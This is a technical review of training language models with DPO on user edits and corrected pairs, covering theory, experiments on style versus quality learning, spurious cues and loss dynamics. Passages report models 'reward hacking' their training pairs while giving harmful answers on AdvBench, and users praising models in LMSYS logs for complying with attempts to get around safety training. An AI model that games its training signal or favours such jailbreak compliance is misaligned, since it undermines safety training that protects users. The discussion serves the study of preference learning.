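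When edits always change a feature in the same direction, no finite reward fits the data. The loss on a pair is about 0.0067 when the reward gap between the two outputs is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. How far the model moves therefore depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training. An unlimited penalty might be welcome for false claims, but exclamation marks get the same penalty if a reviewer always deletes them and never adds one.

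The equation also fails when edits form a cycle. Suppose users usually turn long replies into bullet points, bullet points into short paragraphs, and short paragraphs into long replies. Each change may make sense to the person making it, but no set of scores can place every version above the one it replaced.

### Three ways to learn from the same edit

An edit can serve as an example to imitate, as the preferred response in a pair, or as a measure of how much work the draft caused. For each use, Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee about the trained policy's *suboptimality*, which is its edit cost plus its penalty for diverging from the reference model, minus the same sum for π*. In each guarantee, n is the number of logged edits, ε is the error the developer will tolerate, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from.

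For supervised training on the edited texts, n of order log(|Π|/δ)/ε² is enough to ensure

suboptimality ≤ ε + O( (1 − γ) · D )

D is the average distance between the reference model and π*, measured as total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). γ is the smallest chance that a user turns a draft straight into the best response. The published bound lets γ vary between prompts, but the form given here assumes it is constant. The second term does not shrink with more data. If users make only small improvements, γ is close to zero, and a model that imitates them perfectly stays almost as far from π* as the drafts were.

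DPO has no such remainder. It can reach suboptimality ε, but according to the full version of the theorem it needs n of order

C² · log(|Π|/δ) / (s² · ε²)

C measures coverage and is large if a policy could match the target on the logged pairs and still go wrong on its own outputs. The other new quantity, s, is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of reward gaps that the model may use. That slope falls exponentially as the range widens. Widening the range from 5 to 10 divides the slope by about 146 and so multiplies the data requirement by more than 20,000. With the infinite gap of a one-way edit, the slope is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also requires the balance equation to hold.

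The third method trains a model to predict edit cost and then uses reinforcement learning to reduce the predicted cost. It needs n of order

[ log(|Π|/δ) + K² · d · log(|F|/δ) ] / ε²

where F is the set of cost functions that training can choose from and d measures how complex that set is. K² is the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses. It equals 1 when the two policies agree and grows when the target favours responses that the log rarely contains. This is the only one of the three guarantees that does not require the balance equation. However, the algorithm behind it must give each response the highest cost that any plausible function assigns to it, which Misra and colleagues call computationally impractical. They did not include it in their experiments.

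### An experiment with strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to summarize articles and write emails. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. It had a hidden list of preferences for each type of source document, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". The *strong* user edited each draft to meet the whole list. The *weak* user picked some of the preferences and ignored the rest, which corresponds to a smaller γ. For each kind of user, there were 20,000 logged edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails. Every trained model then wrote responses to 200 new prompts for a strong user. Here edit cost means edit distance divided by the length of the model's response, averaged over three runs:

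| Method | Summaries, strong-user logs | Summaries, weak-user logs | Emails, strong-user logs | Emails, weak-user logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and supervised loss combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, DPO with strong-user logs left the model worse than before training. Its cost was 1.08, which means the user made more changes than there were tokens in the response. The combined loss lowered the cost to 0.21. On emails, DPO had the lowest cost with both kinds of log, but with strong-user logs its lead over the combined loss (0.337 against 0.344) was well within the variation between runs. DPO also beat supervised training on summaries with weak-user logs, but the gap was smaller than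 the variation between supervised runs (0.19).

The theory explains why supervised training did much better on summaries when the logged edits were complete, and why DPO on emails did equally well with either kind of user. It does not explain why complete edits made DPO worse on summaries. One possible reason is that strong users change more of each draft, which leaves more differences for DPO to exaggerate.

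The last row of the table shows results for a bandit algorithm, which tries several trained models on live prompts and gradually favours the one with the lowest edit cost. Its largest shortfall from the best method in any column was 0.159, almost the same as the combined loss's 0.161. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user, DPO trained on strong-user logs again did worse on summaries than the untrained model. On emails, DPO stayed in first place only when trained on weak-user logs.

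Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit, whatever settings the researchers tried. The researchers therefore cut off each response, whatever the method, once it had repeated 200 characters in a row. Without this cut, these figures would probably have been worse for DPO and the combined loss. The researchers also chose each model's settings by how much probability it gave to held-out edits, which favours imitation.

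The experiment also differs from the theory in two ways. The proofs use DPO without its β factor, which is equivalent to setting β = 1, whereas the experiments tried 0.1 and 0.5. If the balance equation held, those smaller values would push the model past the target. The model also wrote its logged drafts by *greedy decoding*, always taking the most probable next token. Each prompt then has only one possible draft, so a pair can never appear in the reverse order, however balanced the users are. The labels are therefore certain, and the formula that turns them into edit costs no longer applies.

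The hidden preferences were also almost entirely about style, so the test rewarded a model for copying the user's style. It cannot show whether DPO would learn a factual repair as readily as a change of tone. Styles sometimes spread to the wrong documents. A model trained with the combined loss wrote a question-and-answer summary for a user who wanted an inquisitive tone with emojis, and a plain summary for a user who wanted questions and answers.

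### Outputs that nobody edits

An output approved without edits contributes nothing to DPO training. With y′ = y, the two implicit rewards are equal whatever the model's parameters are, so the loss stays at log 2 and the gradient is zero.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 answers. Users accept 800 and edit 200, and 90% of each group open with a greeting. The edits are terse and leave out the greeting. DPO then trains on 180 pairs in which only the rejected answer has a greeting, and on none in which only the preferred answer has one. The model learns to avoid greetings, although 720 accepted answers had one. Users accepted 80% of the answers with a greeting and 80% of those without, so greetings made no difference to whether users edited.

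The balance equation does not help here, because it depends only on the ratio between opposite changes. One group of users might delete 20% of greetings and add a greeting to 2% of the answers that lack one, while a second group deletes 0.2% and adds one to 0.02%. Both groups have a ratio of ten to one, so DPO has the same optimum for both, even though the second group is content with almost everything the model writes.

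Other uses of the log keep the approvals. Supervised training on all 1,000 final texts would teach the model to greet people 72% of the time. A cost model would learn that a greeting leads to 0.4 tokens of editing on average, if deleting one means removing two tokens. A combined loss like the one Misra and colleagues used also keeps the approvals, through its supervised part.

The choice of which outputs to edit can also carry useful information. Let e(x, y) be the probability that a user edits response y at all. For a corrector who rewrites edited responses from scratch, the reward that best fits the pairs becomes

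log [ h(y | x) / μ(y | x) ] − log e(x, y) + C(x)

The new term lowers the reward of responses that users often edit. In the earlier example with the stylistic marker, being correct multiplied a response's odds of being the correction by 6. If users edit wrong answers four times as often as right ones, that factor rises to 24, which helps but is still far below the marker's 171. The term also penalizes anything else that prompts editing, including length if impatient users shorten long answers whether or not they are right. Developers who know e can correct for this term by weighting the pairs, as a later section explains. In the greeting example, e is the same with and without a greeting, so the term cancels and all the bias comes from the edits themselves.

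Selection also depends on which users edit. If one user in five prefers terse answers and does all the editing, the pairs reflect only that user's taste. The other four users' approvals outnumber the edits but produce no pairs. If a model trained on these pairs stopped including greetings, those four users would put them back in the next round of coactive learning. A stored log can't include those corrections because it was collected before the model changed.

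*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to count approvals without retraining the model. Its framework, PRELUDE, uses a language model to turn past edits into a short description of what the user seems to want, such as "bullet points", and adds that description to later prompts. Its algorithm, CIPHER, stores a description for each past task and retrieves those from the tasks most similar to the current one. If the user makes few or no changes, CIPHER keeps the description used to generate the response and treats it as confirmed. If the model were asked to explain an empty edit instead, it would wrongly infer that the user has no preference.

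Across 200 tasks with GPT-4 simulating the user, CIPHER reduced total edit distance from 48,269 tokens to 32,974 on summaries and from 31,103 to as little as 8,391 on emails. Two simpler methods inferred one preference for all types of document. On summaries, they raised the total to 65,218 and 57,915, so learning from edits was worse than not learning at all when a preference was applied to documents other than those it came from.

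The simulated user, GPT-4, also had a selection problem. It changed every response it was asked to edit, even those that already met the stated preferences. The researchers therefore had to ask it first whether a response was satisfactory, and request an edit only if it was not. A developer who uses a stronger model as corrector without this first step gets a log with no approvals and many edits that fix nothing.

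Human editors left many more outputs unedited. Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit summaries to fit a stated preference, and to change nothing if a summary already fitted. On average, they left unedited 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of those written by a model given the true preference. The edits to the other 23% may reflect the model's failure to follow the preference or the editors' own taste. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because outside a study a user may accept a mediocre draft that is not worth the time to fix.

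### Feedback in real chat logs

In ordinary chat, few people rewrite the model's answer. They react in their next message by rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, supplying the right answer or asking for something missing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines such reactions in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people go to compare models. WildChat comes from a service that offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs, so its conversations are closer to everyday use.

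The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. At later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, so these rates do not describe chat in general. Feedback also appears only if the conversation continues, so the labels do not capture the approval of users who leave after a good answer or the complaints of users who give up in frustration.

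People can recognize feedback fairly reliably, but the model in this study often missed it. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa fell to 0.60 when they also had to identify the type of feedback. GPT-4o-mini, given instructions and examples, found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Preference pairs built from messages flagged this way would miss most of the complaints and include many false ones.

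Praise is biased too. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS logs, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around the model's safety training. Treating all praise as a sign of a good response would therefore reward some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to remove. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

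A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give the example of a user who corrects a fact, points out a length limit, suggests a kitchen analogy and asks for a poem. Every valid answer needs the first two, but the analogy is optional and the poem is unrelated to the original answer. If a model rewrites its answer to satisfy the whole message, the preferred side of the pair includes all four. They add that models rewriting an answer tend to change too much, for example altering the organization or style while correcting a fact.

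One argument for corrections is that they concentrate training on the model's failures. Liu and colleagues tested a related idea with supervised training and found no consistent advantage in choosing prompts that had led to complaints. From each of two collections, they took 20,000 such prompts and 20,000 random ones, and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones being trained, write new answers to both sets. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the answers, which gives four comparisons. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short conversational questions, training on the complaint prompts gave better results in two comparisons and training on the random prompts did in the other two. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, the random prompts gave better results in all four. The largest gap was 56.2 against 51.7, and the other three were small compared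 with the variation between runs.

Training directly on praise and complaints also gave mixed results. The researchers used KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad rather than on pairs. With the LMSYS logs, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.09 to 3.88.

Approvals proved more useful in a controlled setting. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers play a game in which a person describes abstract shapes and a model has to select them. After each round of games, the model reread the conversations and used the person's next message to judge whether each of its moves was well received. The researchers then retrained it. Over six rounds, the best version's success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, redeployed at the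 end as a check, reached only 33%, so the improvement was not simply due to players giving better instructions.

That best version trained only on moves that had drawn a positive reaction. Versions that also learned from negative reactions generally did worse. Chen and colleagues explain that a negative reaction rules out one of very many possible moves but does not show which move would have been right. A correction supplies a better answer, so the result does not carry over directly to corrected pairs. But it does show that a model can improve a great deal from approvals, which DPO on edits discards. The game made approvals easy to collect, because players had to keep talking until they finished or ran out of turns, and nearly every move drew a reaction.

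## Evidence that models learn style instead of quality

The author ratio predicts that DPO on corrected pairs will teach a model the corrector's habits along with any improvement in content, and will often teach the habits more strongly. *More is Less* provides one test of this in safety training, where a model has to learn to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the two responses. Models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over their own gave harmful answers far more often than models trained on judged pairs of their own answers.

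### Seven datasets from the same prompts

The experiment used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six first had supervised training on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. Wang and colleagues then built preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and ran DPO with β = 0.1 for three passes through the data.

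To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and the attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The last column averages the rates of all six models:

| Preferred and rejected responses | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
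| A larger open model's answer over the model's own | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Reward model's best and worst from six small models | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Reward model's best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Reward model's best and worst from the model itself | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

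In the top three datasets, the model's own answer always loses to one from another source, as in corrected pairs. For each of the six models, all three gave worse results than any of the other four datasets, and judged pairs from the model itself always gave the lowest rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, another safety dataset, and judged pairs from the model itself again produced the safest models.

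To compare general abilities, the researchers trained the models on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and ran five tests of knowledge and reasoning. For any given model, the average score differed by at most two percentage points between datasets, but scores on individual tests sometimes differed more. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 learned to prefer GPT-4o's answers, it scored 0.37 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 0.47 when trained on the original pairs. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 0.50 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.39 with the original pairs. The safety experiment used different training prompts, so these scores don't show whether the models that failed the safety test kept their general abilities.

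### Low loss and separable pairs

Two diagnostics led Wang and colleagues to blame superficial cues. The first was the training loss, which starts at 0.69 in DPO. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. With judged pairs of the model's own answers, it stayed fairly high and declined slowly. The researchers call the fast drop reward hacking, because the models ranked their training pairs almost perfectly but still gave harmful answers.

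The other diagnostic was a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text to predict which side of a pair it came from. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and nearly all of the model's own answers close to 0. On the judged pairs, the scores of the two sides overlapped much more.

The researchers plotted attack success against the classifier's loss and found that the safest models had trained on pairs that were moderately hard to separate. They suggest that pairs that are too easy to separate let a model rely on surface features, while pairs that are too hard differ little in safety or have contradictory labels.

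High separability is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the cue is spurious. Suppose every preferred response refuses a harmful request and every rejected one complies. A classifier could separate them using the word "cannot" alone, even though the model should learn to refuse. The datasets in the plot also differ in who wrote the answers and how the answers were labeled, so the plot cannot show that changing separability alone would make a model safer.

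### Controls for length, format and relevance

Wang and colleagues then looked for the feature responsible by removing one difference at a time from the pairs that prefer human-chosen answers over the model's own. These pairs had an attack success rate of 0.51.

- **Length.** Matching the average length of the two sides gave a rate of 0.49.
- **Format.** The models' own answers contained stray speaker labels, list symbols and placeholder tags. Deleting these gave 0.60.
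- **Relevance.** GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed its prompt. Keeping only pairs with equal ratings gave 0.53.

With 100 test prompts, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.05, so all three changes could be due to chance. The controls make it unlikely that any one of these features explains most of the problem, but they could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

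They also don't rule out that many small habits act together. Suppose two authors differ in 20 independent habits, each found in 60% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones. Someone who looks for only one habit, and guesses when both responses or neither has it, will identify the preferred response 60% of the time. Counting all 20 raises this to about 90%, and removing any one of them lowers it by less than a percentage point. Removing cues one at a time would therefore barely change a model's accuracy, even if it had learned only style.

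### Could wrong labels explain the result?

Another explanation, which does not depend on a spurious cue, is that GPT-4o's preferred answer was sometimes more harmful than the model's own, and DPO on those pairs taught the model to refuse less. The models had already had safety training, so some of their own answers were probably refusals. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in each pair, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often it was more harmful. In the judged pairs, a reward model had compared the answers, which should have prevented many such errors.

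The paper describes an experiment that could have separated the two explanations, in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own, but the results table omits it. The closest substitute is the pool of 11 models. The average rate falls from 0.54 with GPT-4o's answers to 0.22 with the pool, about four fifths of the way to the 0.14 for judged pairs from the model itself. However, the pool both added a judge and let the same model's answers appear on either side of a pair, so either change could account for the improvement.

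The most informative comparison in the table is between two datasets with the same human-chosen preferred answers but different rejected answers. In the original dataset, the rejected answer is the one people liked less. Replacing it with the trained model's own answer raised the average attack success rate from 0.26 to 0.57. The increase was at least 0.27 for every model, which is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 100 test prompts.

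The change in authorship would explain the increase. Closely related models wrote both answers in the original pairs, so their shared habits largely cancelled out, but they no longer did once one answer was replaced. Wrong labels would also explain the increase, because people had compared the human-chosen answer only with the original alternative, not with its replacement.

The table also has no attack success rate for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether training on GPT-4o's answers made them less safe or only failed to make them safer. The paper's other safety measure searches answers for stock refusal phrases. By that measure, all six models did at least as well when trained on data from the pool of 11 models as on judged pairs of their own outputs. GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable, because a model can decline without using a stock phrase, but the claim that a model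 learns safety best from its own outputs depends on those scores.

### A later test on general tasks

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem outside safety. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues took a dataset in which a judge model had ranked many models' answers to each prompt. They rebuilt it with answers from only two related models, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. Geng and colleagues had reported good results with this method.

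Across six trained models and seven benchmarks, training on the judged data raised scores by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Training on the Qwen3 pairs lowered them by 0.4 points and left three of the six models worse than before. Yet the implicit reward was about 27% more accurate at ranking the training pairs when two fixed models had written them. As in the safety experiment, models that fit their training pairs better turned out worse.

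Curci and colleagues also derive how well a single cue predicts the label. If a feature appears in a share p⁺ of preferred responses and p⁻ of rejected ones, and the two authors write independently, a rule that uses only this feature ranks pairs correctly with probability

½ + ½ · | p⁺ − p⁻ |

when it guesses on ties. For the closing offer in the earlier example, this gives 92.5%. The formula also applies within each subject area, so an overall average can hide a strong cue. If the preferred author uses bullet points in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of coding answers, and the rejected author does the opposite, bullet points look uninformative across an evenly mixed dataset. Within each subject, they identify the preferred answer 80% of the time.

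Length was an obvious cue in some of the rebuilt datasets. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3-4B pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. Pairs from two OLMo models had almost no length difference, but training on them still gave smaller gains than training on the judged data. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of mathematics answers, such as bold text and numbered lists, but not length. In the two datasets they examined, the classifier scored the preferred answer above a randomly chosen rejected one 83% and 100% of the time.

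This experiment also changed the judge and the authors together, so the researchers tried adding authors without adding a judge. For the four trained models in this comparison, the average gains were:

| Source of the pairs | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two fixed models | 0.4 |
| Largely the same models, mixed together | 0.7 |
| Nine models, ranked by their benchmark scores | 1.0 |
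| Original judged dataset | 2.5 |

Mixing authors helped a little, which fits the spurious-cue explanation. Most of the gap remained, but six of the nine models still wrote only preferred answers or only rejected ones, so their habits still predicted the label. Better labels from the judge could account for the rest of the gap.

### Planting a known cue

Experimenters can avoid much of this ambiguity by adding the cue themselves. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, first work out what should happen in a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Let μ be the vector of average feature differences between preferred and rejected responses, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of those differences. As long as the reward gaps stay small, DPO settles where it has changed the weights by

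(2/β) · Σ⁻¹μ

A cue can gain weight either because it is more common on the preferred side, which makes its entry in μ nonzero, or because its differences tend to accompany differences in quality, which affects Σ. Collecting more pairs improves the estimates of μ and Σ but doesn't change their true values, so the cue keeps its weight.

The same held for a small neural network. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' summary of the work, describes a test on data in which the cues pointed to the worse option. The network's accuracy was about 25%, half of what random guessing would give, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. The researchers also trained a small Llama model to choose between two hotels. In training, the better hotel usually had certain irrelevant features, such as particular street numbers. The summary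 reports that the model chose badly once those features favoured the worse hotel.

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, always labeled the safe response as preferred, and inserted different numbers of an emoji into the two responses. The safe response usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. A small Llama model's accuracy on this test was only 59.3%, even after the researchers added 500 randomly selected pairs designed to weaken the emoji cue. Because the labels were always correct, they cannot explain the failure.

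In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), the cue was in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue pointing to the right answer. The preferred response was the correct letter, and the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong one. They then moved the cue to a wrong answer and recorded how often the model gave that answer the highest score:

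| β | Cue on the wrong answer | No cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Models relied on the cue most when β was smallest, which fits the way a small β exaggerates differences between the two sides. Random guessing among the five answers would pick the marked one 20% of the time, so the model trained with β = 0.5 may have learned very little. Its result therefore does not show that a large β protects a model. Because the cue was part of the prompt, the experiment shows reliance on a shortcut but does not test whether models imitate an author.

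*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested how often a cue has to be right before a model relies on it. During reinforcement learning, the researchers put a formatting cue in some prompts and varied the share of those prompts that they paired with a search tool. When the share was 80% or more, the model also used search on mathematics problems that contained the cue. At 70% or below, this behavior largely disappeared. The researchers leave open whether other cues and larger training runs would have a similar threshold.

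The optimum for DPO has no such threshold. Suppose exactly one response in each pair contains a cue, and that response is preferred in 55% of pairs for reasons unrelated to the cue. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the cue's odds by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7. At 80%, the multiplier is about one million. Real training stops well before the optimum, so weak cues may do little damage, but a corrector's habits can predict the preferred response far more than 55% of the time.

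A model also might not use every cue in its data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a way to check this for multiple-choice questions whose right answer has a giveaway feature. The researchers test the model once with the giveaway removed and once with it attached to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the giveaway scores lower in the second test. To test the models in *More is Less* in a similar way, researchers could rewrite harmful answers in GPT-4o's style and refusals in each model's own style, then check which get the higher implicit reward.

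### Does the quality of the preferred response matter more?

Pan and colleagues conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred response largely determines how well DPO works. This seems at first to conflict with the safety results, because it implies that GPT-4o's answers should have been more useful as preferred responses than those of a 7-billion-parameter model.

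Their evidence for general conversation is strong. They scored responses with a reward model, then varied the preferred response's score separately from the gap between it and the rejected response's score. When the gap was roughly constant, better preferred responses raised AlpacaEval 2 results by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Changing only the gap, with the same preferred responses, made a difference of 0.8 to 1.4 points.

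Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers built their pairs. Pan and colleagues collected responses from several models, scored each one with a reward model, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. In the safety experiment, the labels depended only on the source of each answer.

The two studies also measured success differently. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge, which may favor the style of a strong model. A trained model could gain points by copying the preferred author's style, so a higher score doesn't rule out style learning. Scores on other tests did not always rise with AlpacaEval 2. When Pan and colleagues trained on prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to as much as 20.9. On a test of following precise instructions, every trained version scored between 66.5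 and 72.7, below the original model's 74.3. Pan and colleagues did not test safety.

Studies still disagree about how much the rejected response matters. Pan and colleagues found that its quality made little difference, whereas Wang and colleagues saw attack success more than double when they replaced the original rejected answers with the model's own. Both findings are consistent with the formula for DPO's optimum. Making a rejected response worse has little effect if the ratio h/μ stays about the same for the kinds of response the preferred author tends to write. Replacing the rejected author changes that ratio, because habits that the preferred and rejected responses used to share now appear only in the preferred ones.

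In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues mixed the trained model's own outputs into existing off-policy data as rejected responses. When 10% of the pairs contained these outputs, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good preferred responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with weak ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. They did not test higher shares because earlier studies had found that too much of this data can make training unstable. In a dataset made up only of corrected pairs, the share is 100% when the logs are fresh. It was also 100% in the online DPO that Pan and colleagues compared with supervised training, but that model kept generating new rejected responses as it changed. Logged responses stay fixed.

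## How training exploits the difference between the two sides

When a developer starts DPO on fresh corrected pairs, the model gives the logged response a fairly high probability and the correction a much lower one. The loss falls whenever the correction becomes more probable relative to the logged response, and it can come close to zero while the model still strongly favours the logged response.

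### A small loss and the wrong order

Let Δ be the log-probability of the correction minus that of the logged response under the model in training, and let Δ_ref be the same difference under the reference model. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

∇L = −β · σ( β(Δ_ref − Δ) ) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the correction's log-probability and lowers the logged response's. The σ factor is the weight from the first section. It depends on how far Δ has moved since training began, not on Δ's current value.

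Suppose the reference model gives the correction a log-probability of −150 and the logged response −60, in natural-log units (nats). If both are 100 tokens long, a typical token has a probability of about 22% in the correction and 55% in the logged response. Δ_ref is −90, and with β = 0.1 training looks like this:

| Δ | Modelled preference for the correction | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
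| −90 (start) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −50 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 (equal probability) | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Closing 40 nats of the 90-nat gap removes 97% of the loss, but the model is still e⁵⁰ times as likely to write the logged response, word for word, as the correction. Reward accuracy, a common training metric, doesn't show the remaining gap. It counts a pair as correct once the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, which happens here after the first small improvement.

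The weight also applies to the whole pair. In the delivery example, the false claim about the kitchen might take up ten tokens, while the other differences are in wording. If changes in wording close the 40-nat gap, the gradient on the false claim drops to about 1/28 of its starting size, even if the claim is as likely as before. Learning the easier habits first can therefore leave too little training signal to correct the factual error.

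Finished models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often models rank the two correctly. Four well-known models did so for 40% to 42% of the pairs in one preference dataset, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect optimization would typically have put them above 90%. DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses beforehand, as Rafailov and colleagues advise, also did little to improve the rankings.

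A model can rank a pair in the wrong order and still be good, because a good answer can be worded in many ways and no single wording has to be more likely than the logged response. Chen and colleagues do not recommend this measure as a test of quality. They found that it rose with win rates early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference model.

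Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, ran an experiment close to the worked example. They trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems with β = 0.1, using the dataset's own solution as the preferred response and the model's answer as the rejected one. For comparison, they also used judged pairs, in which GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers from the model. The table gives average log-probabilities per token before and after training, and the share of test answers that earned full marks:

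| Training data | Preferred response | Rejected response | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Dataset solution over model's answer | −1.43 to −1.27 | −0.35 to −0.43 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Judged pairs | −0.360 to −0.363 | −0.363 to −0.367 | 29.9% | 80.2% |

Training on the dataset's solutions closed only about a fifth of the original gap. On MATH, the source of the training problems, the model did nearly as well as when trained on judged pairs, but it lost seven points on a test set from another source. The smaller Baichuan2-13B closed almost half of the gap, and its share of full marks on MATH fell from 6.0% to 4.8%.

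### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this early loss of gradient *premature satisfaction*. It affects pairs with a negative Δ_ref, which they call pessimistic. About 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback were pessimistic, even when the reference model had already been trained on preferences. With fresh corrected pairs, the share should be close to 100%, because the reference model wrote the rejected side.

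HyPO replaces Δ_ref in the loss with max(0, Δ_ref). In the worked example, Δ_ref becomes 0 and the weight starts at 0.9999. The weight is still 0.99 after the correction gains 40 nats relative to the logged output, and it falls to one half only when the two responses are equally likely. Bringing it down to 0.018 would take a gain of 130 nats, compared with 40 under the original loss.

In a direct comparison with DPO on UltraFeedback, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and a judge preferred its answers 55.9% of the time. The full method, which also uses a better reference model and a fixed extra margin, scored an average of 8.9 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Without those two additions, the advantage was 4.7 points, so the change to Δ_ref accounts for about half of the gain.

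These results come from pairs labelled by a judge. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method can amplify wrong labels, since it keeps training the model toward a label even when the reference model was right to disagree. This risk is serious in a dataset like Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, where a judge confirmed only slightly more than half of the labels. Even with correct labels, the extra 90 nats would train the model in the corrector's habits as well as the repair. Premature satisfaction reduces what the model learns from a corrected pair, but it also limits how far the model moves toward the corrector.

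### When both responses lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so training can reduce it by changing either one. In the worked example, Δ reaches −50 if the correction rises from −150 to −110, or if the correction falls to −160 and the logged response falls to −110. The loss is 0.018 in both cases, but in the second, both responses have become less likely and the lost probability has gone to text that nobody rated.

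Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of it went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "Yes" became more likely.

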